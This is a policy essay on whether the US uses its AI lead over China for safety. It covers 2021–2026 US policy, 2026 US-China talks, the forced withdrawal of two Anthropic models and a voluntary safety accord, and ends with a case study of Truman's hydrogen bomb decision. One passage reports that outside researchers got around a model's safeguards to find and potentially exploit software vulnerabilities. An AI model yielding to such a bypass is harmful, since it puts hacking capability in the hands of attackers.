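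Shared alarm also played some part in the 2026 talks. Beall notes that before the May summit Bessent had named weaponisation and runaway AI as two risks that demanded the leaders' attention. By September several AI companies had reported worrying incidents, and the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes AI's place at the top of the summit agenda to concern about catastrophic risks. The American lead can hardly explain the timing, since the lead was about as long as usual.

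Trade may explain part of it. The two governments held their first AI dialogue under this arrangement during September's trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the state visit that followed, they also extended their trade truce by two months. Two leaders who wanted a friendly summit could announce an incident channel without giving up much. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, concludes from the visit that neither country intends to slow down.

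The best sign of American influence is that the dialogue is between two countries, since China prefers to work through the United Nations. A reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether this format, which was closer to the American approach, marked a change of position. In Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), the ministry's spokesman repeats that the UN should be the main channel but welcomes talks with Washington, so any concession was small.

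On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. These details could matter more than the announcement. If the channel carried honest reports of what had gone wrong inside each country's companies, it could give both governments the shared understanding of the danger that a larger deal would need.

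Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and that this had "nothing to do with competition". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. China agreed even though the United States had tightened its chip rules that week, so American pressure does not rule out small agreements. But unlike a deal to slow AI development, the pledge does not require China to give up any ground in the AI race.

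## What the US government did with its AI lead, 2021 to 2026

The fifth premise is that a leader will choose caution when AI reaches a dangerous stage. The United States has been ahead of China in frontier AI since at least 2021, so its government's conduct tests this premise. The years before 2026 are a weak test, because few officials then thought the dangerous stage had arrived. By September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies were telling officials that it was close.

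Officials could lengthen the lead, sell part of it, add safety checks without slowing development, or slow development. The table sorts their main steps by these four options.

| Date | Step | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Final report of the National Security Commission on AI | Called for a longer lead |
| September 2022 | Speech by Jake Sullivan | Called for a longer lead |
| October 2022 | Chip controls | Lengthened the lead |
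| October 2023 | Executive order on AI | Added safety checks |
| October 2024 | National security memorandum | Lengthened the lead and added voluntary checks |
| January 2025 | Revocation of the 2023 order | Removed safety checks |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Lengthened the lead, with a few checks |
| July and August 2025 | Return of H20 chip sales to China | Sold part of the lead |
| December 2025 | Approval of H200 chip sales to China | Sold part of the lead |
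| June 2026 | Executive order on early access to models | Added voluntary checks |
| June 2026 | Forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models | Interrupted the use of two models |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Added voluntary checks |

None of these steps was a decision to slow American AI development. The June withdrawal came closest, and it lasted less than three weeks.

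### From 2021 to 2024

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, in 2018. In its final report, the commission warned that the United States was unprepared to compete or defend itself in the age of AI. For military and economic reasons, it wanted the country to stay at least two generations (roughly four years) ahead of China in making advanced chips. It also wanted the armed forces to test AI systems thoroughly before relying on them, and the United States to commit publicly that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, but it didn't connect these recommendations to any extra time a lead might provide.

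In September 2022, Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, dropped the earlier goal of staying a couple of generations ahead in important technologies. For chips and other foundational technologies, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." A government with a fixed target can decide what to do with any lead beyond it, but under Sullivan's rule no part of the lead is ever spare. He was talking mainly about chips, however, and a government could in principle follow his rule for chips while slowing the training of models.

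Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of tools for making advanced chips, and of chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links but kept most of the computing speed. The department restricted those too in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20. When officials announced the original rules, they cited Chinese weapons, military planning and surveillance. They did not present the controls as a way to gain time for AI safety, although Anthropic and others now defend them partly on that ground.

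The October 2023 executive order was the first federal attempt to monitor frontier AI development as it happened. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to report any training run above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, along with how they protected the model weights and what their safety tests found. A company that reported alarming results could still continue training and release the model.

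By Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the order's main reporting limit. The order would not have required the company to report them unless the Commerce Department had lowered the limit, as the order allowed.

In his national security memorandum of October 2024, Biden sought both to extend the US lead and to increase testing. He told intelligence agencies to treat foreign spying on American AI companies as a priority, and he told the government's AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, to test at least two frontier models before release if the companies agreed. In a speech presenting the memorandum, Sullivan argued that safety work would help the government adopt AI faster, because officials hesitate to use systems they do not trust. That may be true, but it justifies safety work as a way to go faster, while the argument that a lead buys a margin for safety depends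 on a government that will sometimes accept going slower.

### Fewer rules and more chip sales in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. Three days later he signed an order that made it federal policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI. The revocation probably saved developers very little time, because reporting a training run does not delay it. But it removed the government's main source of information about training runs, which officials would have needed if they had wanted to slow the runs.

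Vice President JD Vance explained the new attitude at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. In his opening statement, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Most of the plan concerns faster innovation, data centres and exports to allies. It also supports research into how AI systems work inside and how to control them, and it gives CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks. These precautions are useful, but none of them would delay a model.

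The chip sales that the administration allowed in the same year are harder to reconcile with a policy of dominance. It banned sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April and reversed the ban in July. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips to China. In December, Trump approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the raw computing power of the H20, in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so in January 2026 the government turned that share into a tariff on chips entering the United States on their way from factories in Taiwan to customers in China. The Commerce Department also capped Nvidia's H200 sales to China at half the number it sold to American customers.

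If a Chinese company bought an H200 for $30,000, the Treasury would receive $7,500 and the company would have a chip above the limits Washington set in October 2022. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the H20 sales, saying they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and Trump stressed that Nvidia's newer chips were not for sale. If Lutnick is right, the sales could lengthen the US lead in the long run by depriving Chinese chipmakers of customers, but in the short run they give China more compute. The effect has been small so far, mainly because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips.

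These sales matter to the argument about caution because they show that the administration was willing to risk some of the lead for revenue and influence. When AI executives asked it nine months later to risk some for safety, officials answered that the country must not lose its lead.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a framework under which companies could choose to let the government examine their most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, contrasts this voluntary approach with what the White House did to Anthropic the same month, which proved that the White House had a "kill switch".

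Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most advanced models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them. According to the CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the instruction covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers to be sure of complying. It presumably had no quick way to find out each user's nationality.

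American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so it can apply in an office in San Francisco. Officials had mostly applied this rule to technology such as chip designs. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) describes it as unprecedented. Garekar says the government had to use export law because the United States has no law on AI safety.

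The government's stated reason was national security, and it was particularly worried about hacking. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports Anthropic's account that researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing supplier, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them use the model to discover software vulnerabilities and potentially exploit them. Officials were already nervous because Anthropic had warned about how good Mythos was at finding such flaws.

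On the night of 30 June, Anthropic announced that Fable 5 was widely available again. It restored Mythos 5 only to a select group of government-approved organisations based in the United States. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said that, at the administration's request, it would temporarily offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the government had approved. A later analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, although Trump's order disclaims any licensing requirement.

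The order cut off public access to two of the strongest American models for 19 days, but it was not a national slowdown. The department did not tell Anthropic to stop training new models, and the company's American staff could apparently keep using the withdrawn ones for research. Losing access would have slowed its foreign researchers, perhaps considerably. Other American companies could carry on as before. Even if the order had halted all frontier work in the country for those 19 days, and China had continued at its ordinary speed, the US would have lost only about 8 percent of an eight-month lead.

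No official is on record saying that the United States could withdraw the models because it was ahead of China. On 23 June, with both models still unavailable, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us." *America's ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that he ranked this above safety and job losses. Bessent also said that China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead, "so we have to stay ahead." He was using the lead as a bargaining advantage, as proponents recommend, but he did not suggest that it also allowed the United States to be more cautious.

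The form of the order also suggests that officials were more concerned with foreign access than with gaining time. Americans could still use the models, although an American criminal could have exploited the same weakness in the safeguards. When Mythos 5 became available again, only organisations in the United States could get it. A government mainly trying to protect its lead from rivals would have made similar choices. Still, export law was the tool officials had, so the form of the order may be weak evidence of their motives.

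The episode is much better evidence for the third premise, about authority. The government acted within days of the models' release and the company complied at once, even though Congress had passed no law authorizing such action. The warning came from researchers at Amazon, so it did not depend on Anthropic's honesty. But officials had not said beforehand what finding would make them withdraw a model, so nobody could have planned for it. An order about foreigners' access would also be a clumsy way to stop a training run, particularly at a company that could staff the project entirely with Americans.

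### Why officials refused to slow down

Bessent gave the most sweeping reason for staying ahead four days before Amodei's September essay, when he said that if China were to pull away in AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Someone who took this literally would not accept even a small chance of losing the lead in exchange for a large improvement in safety, and would be hard to persuade that any lead was long enough to use for safety.

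Trump replied to the essay on 13 September, while in Ireland. "We're leading China in AI," he told reporters, and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins." According to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he said guardrails were possible, then blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. Amodei and Trump agree that the United States is ahead, but Amodei concludes that the lead leaves room for some precautions, while Trump concludes that taking them could put the lead at risk.

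House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar case on CNN the same day. He said that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China." He wanted the companies to take the lead in making AI safer. Johnson assumed that any hurried regulation would be enough to lose the race, which is hard to believe when the US is six to nine months ahead. For example, a rule requiring outside tests need not delay a model by more than a few weeks.

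Trump also denied that there was much danger. On 14 September, during a phone call that Nvidia's Jensen Huang took on stage at a conference, he called the warnings "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports his view that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT". The June withdrawal fits this approach, since the government stepped in when it saw a particular danger and otherwise left the companies alone. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on the president recognising a danger in time, and Trump was dismissing the warnings.

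Officials also questioned the companies' motives, but inconsistently. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks, his former AI adviser, thought the leading companies wanted rules that would protect them from newer rivals. The same rules would be unlikely to both ruin the leading companies and protect them. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports the president's complaint that the push for a slowdown benefits China, which is hard to reconcile with Chinese state media calling it a plan to contain China.

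Sacks had a better point when he told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." He wrote that he would support a decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. Bessent took the same position. When an interviewer asked him in October about executives who wanted regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). He also said in the interview that the United States could not lose its lead to the Chinese.

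These two remarks are hard to reconcile. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the companies behind the September calls, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, build most of the frontier models the United States is relying on to compete with China. If they all took Bessent's advice, the national lead would shrink as much as under a government order. Perhaps Bessent did not expect them all to take it, or he may have thought that one company's slowdown would reduce the lead only a little if the others kept going. That is true, but it would also gain the country little time.

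Bessent's own proposal was to make creators liable for what they build, which he told a House committee on 15 September was the best guarantee of safety (Wright, 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). He thought even the narrow antitrust waiver Amodei wanted for safety talks would be a step towards letting companies write their own rules. Liability gives a company a good reason to prevent harms it could afford to pay for. It works much less well for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and nobody could collect damages after the kind of catastrophe Amodei fears most. It also doesn't address the fear that a less careful competitor will develop powerful AI first.

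Trump's refusal is weaker evidence against the fifth premise than it seems, because a leader who thinks the danger is a hoax has no reason to do anything to avoid it. He might act differently after a serious accident. Bessent's position is stronger evidence. He took the risks seriously enough to discuss rogue AI agents with China's vice premier in September, as Stan reports, but he still put staying ahead first. He seems to hold both beliefs that proponents want officials to hold, that the danger is real and that the United States is ahead, without drawing their conclusion.

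### The Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump brought the heads of the leading AI companies to the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the agreement has four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training as well as after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems.
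2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the problems get fixed.

Banks manage financial risk in much the same way. The first layer is the most relevant here because it applies during training and could catch a dangerous model before anyone outside the company used it. But the companies did not agree to stop training if a problem appeared, and the Accord sets no deadline for fixing one. A strict board could order a halt, but it would be deciding alone while competitors kept working, and it would have a duty to shareholders, who might lose a great deal.

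The Accord creates no legal requirements, though its text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei signed but called it only "a start", whereas Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility thanks to Trump's leadership. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

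The administration has since added deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to set up their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards for the audits are settled. That may be sensible if the auditors help to write the standards, but it also lets each company pick an auditor whose approach it likes.

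### Whether testing is already a use of the lead

A defender of the government's record could say that "slowing down" is too narrow a test. On this view, a country with no lead could not risk outside auditors, a month of government testing before each release, or the withdrawal of two of its best models. The United States can take these steps because it is ahead, so it is already using its lead for safety. Amodei's case for reasonable precautions supports this view.

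The defence is partly right, because tests and audits use staff and compute that could have gone into building stronger models, and a government in a very close race might well skip them. But they reduce the lead very little. Suppose an American company releases a new model every four months, and the government examines each one for 30 days before release. Each model then reaches the public a month late, but the delays don't accumulate, so the lead in released models shrinks by only one month in total. Meanwhile, the company can use each new model internally to build the next, so its lead in unreleased models need not shrink at all.

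Under Amodei's proposed waiting period, by contrast, delays add up from one model to the next. One simple way to tell the two kinds of rule apart is to ask whether they postpone the training of the next, more powerful model. By that standard, neither the 30-day examinations nor the Accord uses up any of the lead, except when a test finds a problem serious enough that a company voluntarily stops.

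Security rules belong in a separate category. When a company protects its model weights from Chinese spies, it keeps the lead from shrinking. This doesn't use any of the lead for safety now, but it could give a later president more time to do so.

Checks may still be very useful as preparation. A president who wanted to slow development in 2027 would need to know what each company was training, and would need evaluators who already understood the models and had worked inside the companies. The Accord could supply some of those evaluators. They would be more useful if they reported their findings to the government as well as to the board, and if an official had the legal power to keep a model from being used in research. Amodei's November outline for a law includes such a power, but the administration has so far preferred to leave the decision to the companies.

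## The hydrogen bomb decision of 1949 and 1950

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb. A committee of the US government's leading scientists then advised against building a hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful, partly on the grounds that the United States was far enough ahead to be safe without it. President Truman rejected their advice and ordered work on the weapon five months after the Soviet test. The advice and its rejection are an early test of the fifth premise, that a leader with a large margin will choose restraint.

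The United States had a large lead in existing weapons. Declassified US figures put its stockpile at about 170 atomic bombs at the end of 1949 and about 300 a year later. Historians usually estimate that the Soviet Union had one bomb and about five on those dates. Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, notes that most American atomic scientists had expected the Soviet Union to need four or five years to match the first American test. It took four years and six weeks, but the Soviet test still shocked most officials and members of Congress.

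An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei. The hydrogen bomb, which its designers called the Super, would use an atomic bomb to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and designers could make the explosion larger by adding more of it, until the bomb was too big for a plane or ship to carry.

### The advice to hold back

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. They met on 29 and 30 October 1949 under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Their report gave an "imaginative and concerted" effort a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). No member at the meeting would endorse the effort. Glenn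 Seaborg, who was in Europe, had written beforehand that he could not bring himself to advise against it.

The eight members present differed only on how firmly the country should commit itself to not building the weapon. Six, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, signed an annex saying that nobody should ever produce a super bomb. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a second annex, which called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" but tied American restraint to a pledge by other countries not to build it. They thought American instruments could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

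Both annexes treat waiting as safe because of the existing US stockpile of atomic bombs, whether or not the Soviet Union showed restraint. If the Soviet Union built a Super and used it, the majority wrote, "reprisals by our large stock of atomic bombs would be comparably effective". Fermi and Rabi thought the same bombs gave the United States adequate means of military retaliation against a country that made or used the weapon.

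The committee would have held back on the hydrogen bomb while extending the American lead in other weapons. It asked for studies of how to produce more bomb material, recommended faster work on battlefield atomic weapons, and supported tests in which a little fusion fuel would boost an ordinary atomic bomb. TIME's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes Oppenheimer conceding at his 1954 security clearance hearing that the majority annex opposed the hydrogen bomb programme itself, not just a crash version of it.

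The committee objected on moral and strategic grounds. Its members feared a weapon that could be used only by slaughtering civilians, and they doubted that it would add much to American strength. They did not fear losing control of the bomb, and they did not ask for time to make it safer. Truman's refusal to give it up is therefore only indirect evidence about what a leader would do if the country could not control its own invention and would protect itself by waiting.

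One question in 1949 did concern physical safety. On 9 November the commission warned Truman that perhaps ten Supers might release enough radioactivity to pollute the atmosphere dangerously. Within about two weeks, further studies had raised the number to many hundreds. A short delay for research was enough to change the estimate greatly, though the new estimate made the weapon look more acceptable. Researchers did not foresee every danger. The hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1954, called Bravo, was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, and its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

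### The case for going ahead

Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, had started the debate on 5 October with a memorandum calling for a "quantum jump". Edward Teller, who had worked on the Super since 1942, joined the campaign, as did the Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez. They soon had the support of Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. McGeorge Bundy, who was national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recounts the campaign in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books.

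Strauss (1949) argued in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that the United States must be as completely armed as any possible enemy. He did not expect "a government of atheists" to give up a weapon on moral grounds. He also warned that if the United States promised restraint and then resumed work during a crisis, the Soviet Union might take this as a sign that the United States meant to attack. This is a reasonable objection to a public renunciation, but it does not apply to quietly giving the project a low priority.

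The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) considered it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. They were sure that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. They asked for a determined effort to find out whether the bomb was feasible, and thought the military case decisively outweighed any moral objections.

Senator McMahon gave the most detailed reply to the committee in *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. He pointed out an apparent inconsistency in the scientists' argument, which called the Super a wholly new kind of weapon yet claimed that ordinary atomic bombs could answer it. He calculated that it would take about 23 atomic bombs to devastate the same area as a Super that destroyed 150 square miles, and about 143 to match one that destroyed 1,000. By that measure, the entire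 American stockpile at the end of 1949 was equivalent to about seven of the smaller Supers, or slightly more than one of the larger.

But the Soviet Union had few targets that large. McMahon put Moscow at about 120 square miles and Leningrad at about 110. By his ratio, about 35 atomic bombs would have covered both cities, leaving about 135 for other targets. He answered that a Super could also destroy fleets, armies and clusters of air bases, and that an attacker with several Supers could strike much faster. These arguments support the Super as a way to fight a war more than they show that the United States needed it to deter one.

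The two sides also disagreed about how much time they had. The table compares their forecasts with what happened.

| Forecast | American Super | Soviet Super |
|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee | Better than even chance within five years | Not certain within a decade |
| Atomic Energy Commission | At least three years | About as long as the American one |
| Strauss | About two years | Possibly well along already |
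| McMahon | As early as the start of 1952 | Possibly within two or three years, or less |
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |

The advocates somewhat overestimated the speed of the American programme and greatly overestimated that of the Soviet one. The committee underestimated the Soviet programme, suggesting that it might need more than ten years. McMahon had good reason for his pessimism, since by his account British and American intelligence had just been wrong by three years about the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb.

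### How Truman decided

The commission split three to two, and *Memorandum for the President by the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (Lilienthal, 1949) sets out both positions. Chairman David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed the Super. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to build the Super if that failed.

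Smyth argued that Truman could reverse a decision to wait more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed. He wanted an early review if new talks on international control failed. Dean replied that publicly renouncing the weapon would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. Which argument is stronger depends on how much harm a late start would do, and the commission did not have an estimate of that.

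All five commissioners accepted that the Soviet Union could probably develop the Super in about the same time as the United States. This largely explains why the stockpile did not reassure Truman. The country was far ahead in the weapons it already had, but officials did not think it was ahead in the next one. Soviet records suggest they were right. The historian David Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* cites a Russian weapons scientist with access to the presidential archive, who concluded that by 1950 the Soviet Union had as rich a stock of ideas for nuclear weapons as the United States. Some of these ideas had come from spies and others from Soviet physicists.

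On 19 November Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. The three met only twice, because Lilienthal and Johnson disagreed so fiercely at the first meeting that Acheson negotiated with each separately. Acheson also talked to Oppenheimer and Conant. He could not understand why they thought the Soviet Union might follow an American example, and Bundy finds that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason.

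Secrecy made it harder to argue that the US lead in atomic bombs made it safe to delay the hydrogen bomb. George Kennan, who headed policy planning at the State Department, never knew how many atomic bombs his country had or how powerful they were, so he could hardly judge whether the stockpile made waiting safe. The public had no chance to debate the question. When newspaper columnists began to write about it in January 1950, Truman pressed for a quick decision so that he could act before the pressure grew.

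By 19 January Truman had told Acheson that the Joint Chiefs' position made good sense. On 31 January the three advisers brought him a two-page recommendation to go ahead, and the meeting lasted seven minutes. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, everyone nodded, and he said, "we have no choice." The answer to his question did not depend on the size of the American stockpile.

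Four days before Truman's January decision, the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed that he had passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. Bundy and Holloway agree that the news came too late to affect that decision. But according to *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990), it strengthened the case for Truman's secret order in March, which turned the project into an all-out effort.

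Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, told the public that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Dean and McMahon had both hoped to use the prospect of the bomb to win such a plan. But neither the US nor the Soviet government asked the other whether both might forgo the weapon, so nobody found out how much that prospect would have helped in negotiations.

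### What a delay would have revealed

The design that Truman had approved did not work. An atomic bomb could not get deuterium hot enough to start fusion, so Teller's group planned to add tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen that fuses more easily. In 1950 the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett calculated that the bomb would need far more tritium than Teller had assumed. Making it would have cut into plutonium production, because a reactor that produced one kilogram of tritium could instead have produced about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Ulam and Fermi then found that even if fusion started, the fuel would probably lose heat faster than it produced it.

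The physicist Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, wrote in a secret 1952 history that every important point of the earlier programme had been wrong. He later told Hirsch and Mathews that his colleagues could have done the calculations before Truman decided, since they already had the data. A few months of study would have given the president a much better idea of what he was ordering. Bethe thought nearly every scientist would have given up after seeing the results, which might have ended the project.

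In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found another method, which used energy from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel before it burned, so that the reaction lost heat more slowly. Bethe called the discovery a series of accidents. Teller disagreed and thought that anyone improving the early designs could have reached the same idea. If Teller was right, the Soviet Union might soon have found it too, and a long American delay would have been riskier than Bethe thought.

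The table lists the main tests. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a thousand kilotons.

| Date | Country and test | Yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1949 | Soviet Union, first atomic test | 20 kilotons | Atomic bomb |
| November 1952 | United States, Mike | 10 megatons | First true hydrogen bomb, too cumbersome to use as a weapon |
| November 1952 | United States, King | 500 kilotons | Very large atomic bomb |
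| August 1953 | Soviet Union, Joe 4 | 400 kilotons | Atomic bomb with fusion fuel added |
| March 1954 | United States, Bravo | 15 megatons | Hydrogen bomb adaptable for aircraft |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | 1.6 megatons | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb |

The American lead in hydrogen bombs is better measured as three years than as nine months. Some writers get nine months by treating Joe 4 as the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, but unlike Mike, it could not be made arbitrarily large.

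### The proposal to postpone the first test

In 1952, Truman's government had another chance to wait. The State Department had appointed five consultants on disarmament. Its *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Oppenheimer, John Dickey, Joseph Johnson, Allen Dulles of the CIA, and Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war. Bundy was the panel's executive secretary.

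The panel proposed postponing the Mike test so that the two countries could first consider an agreement not to test hydrogen bombs. Such an agreement would not need inspectors on Soviet territory, because each country could watch for the other's explosions from a distance. Nobody could be confident that a hydrogen bomb would work without testing it, so a test ban would also have kept either side from relying on the weapon. Once one country had exploded a hydrogen bomb, the other would be unlikely to accept a ban. The panel also worried that Soviet scientists would learn about the bomb's design from Mike's fallout.

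Bush urged Acheson to delay the test to make room for an agreement, but Acheson refused to change the plan. Pentagon officials wanted to move faster. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, Foster asked for a review of the whole effort that year on the grounds that recent progress had been so significant. Truman never heard Bush's argument for delay. He did hear a separate suggestion to wait until after the November election, but rejected it because he did not want politics to affect national security.

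This refusal is in some ways better evidence about the fifth premise than the one in 1950. The United States now had a promising design as well as a much larger stockpile, and the panel asked it only to postpone a test. The United States was about three years ahead of the Soviet Union, but American officials did not know that, because they had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme until Joe 4 exploded in August 1953. They assumed the Soviet Union was working as hard as it could.

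### Whether waiting would have been safe

York, a physicist who worked on the American hydrogen bomb and became the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in his 1975 book *The Advisors* that restraint would have done the United States little harm. He explained his reasoning in an article the same year, in which he assumes that the United States follows the committee's advice and that the Soviet Union ignores the American example and continues its own work.

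In York's scenario, the United States already has the equally powerful King when Joe 4 explodes in August 1953. It detects the Soviet explosion, recognises that the bomb used some fusion, and begins its own crash programme. York expects this programme to take no longer than the real one, and probably less time, because of better computers and the results of the booster tests. He then considers two dates for the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb.

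| | What happened | York's most probable case | York's worst plausible case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme begins in the US | 1950 | After August 1953 | After August 1953 |
| First American hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet hydrogen bomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the Soviet Union would have tested first by about five months. York thinks this would have mattered little, since a country typically needs several years to get from a first test to a large number of usable weapons, and the United States had more factories. The United States would also still have had its atomic bombs. By the end of 1955, the actual American stockpile held about 2,400 nuclear weapons of all kinds, compared with an estimated 200 in the Soviet Union.

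York's most probable case depends on the Soviet Union having learned from the Mike test. Hirsch and Mathews make a similar argument, and Bethe told them that Soviet scientists could have worked out from the fallout that the fuel had been compressed. Evidence from Russian archives has since weakened this claim. Holloway reports that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from the test. They kept working on a version of Teller's failed design until early 1954, and only then found the method that produced the 1955 bomb.

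The same records support another part of York's case. According to Holloway, Truman's decision and the Mike and Bravo tests all made the Soviet effort more urgent. American restraint might therefore have delayed the Soviet hydrogen bomb, even though Soviet scientists learned nothing from the fallout. The archives do not show how long any delay would have been, so York's dates of 1957 and 1958 remain a guess.

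The archives also don't suggest that the Soviet Union would have stopped. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who did most to design its hydrogen bombs, proposed the idea behind Joe 4 in 1948, more than a year before Truman's decision, according to AIP's *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*. In a passage quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as "a clever feint" or "the manifestation of stupidity". He thought they would have responded the same way in either case, by avoiding the supposed trap and taking advantage of the Americans' mistake.

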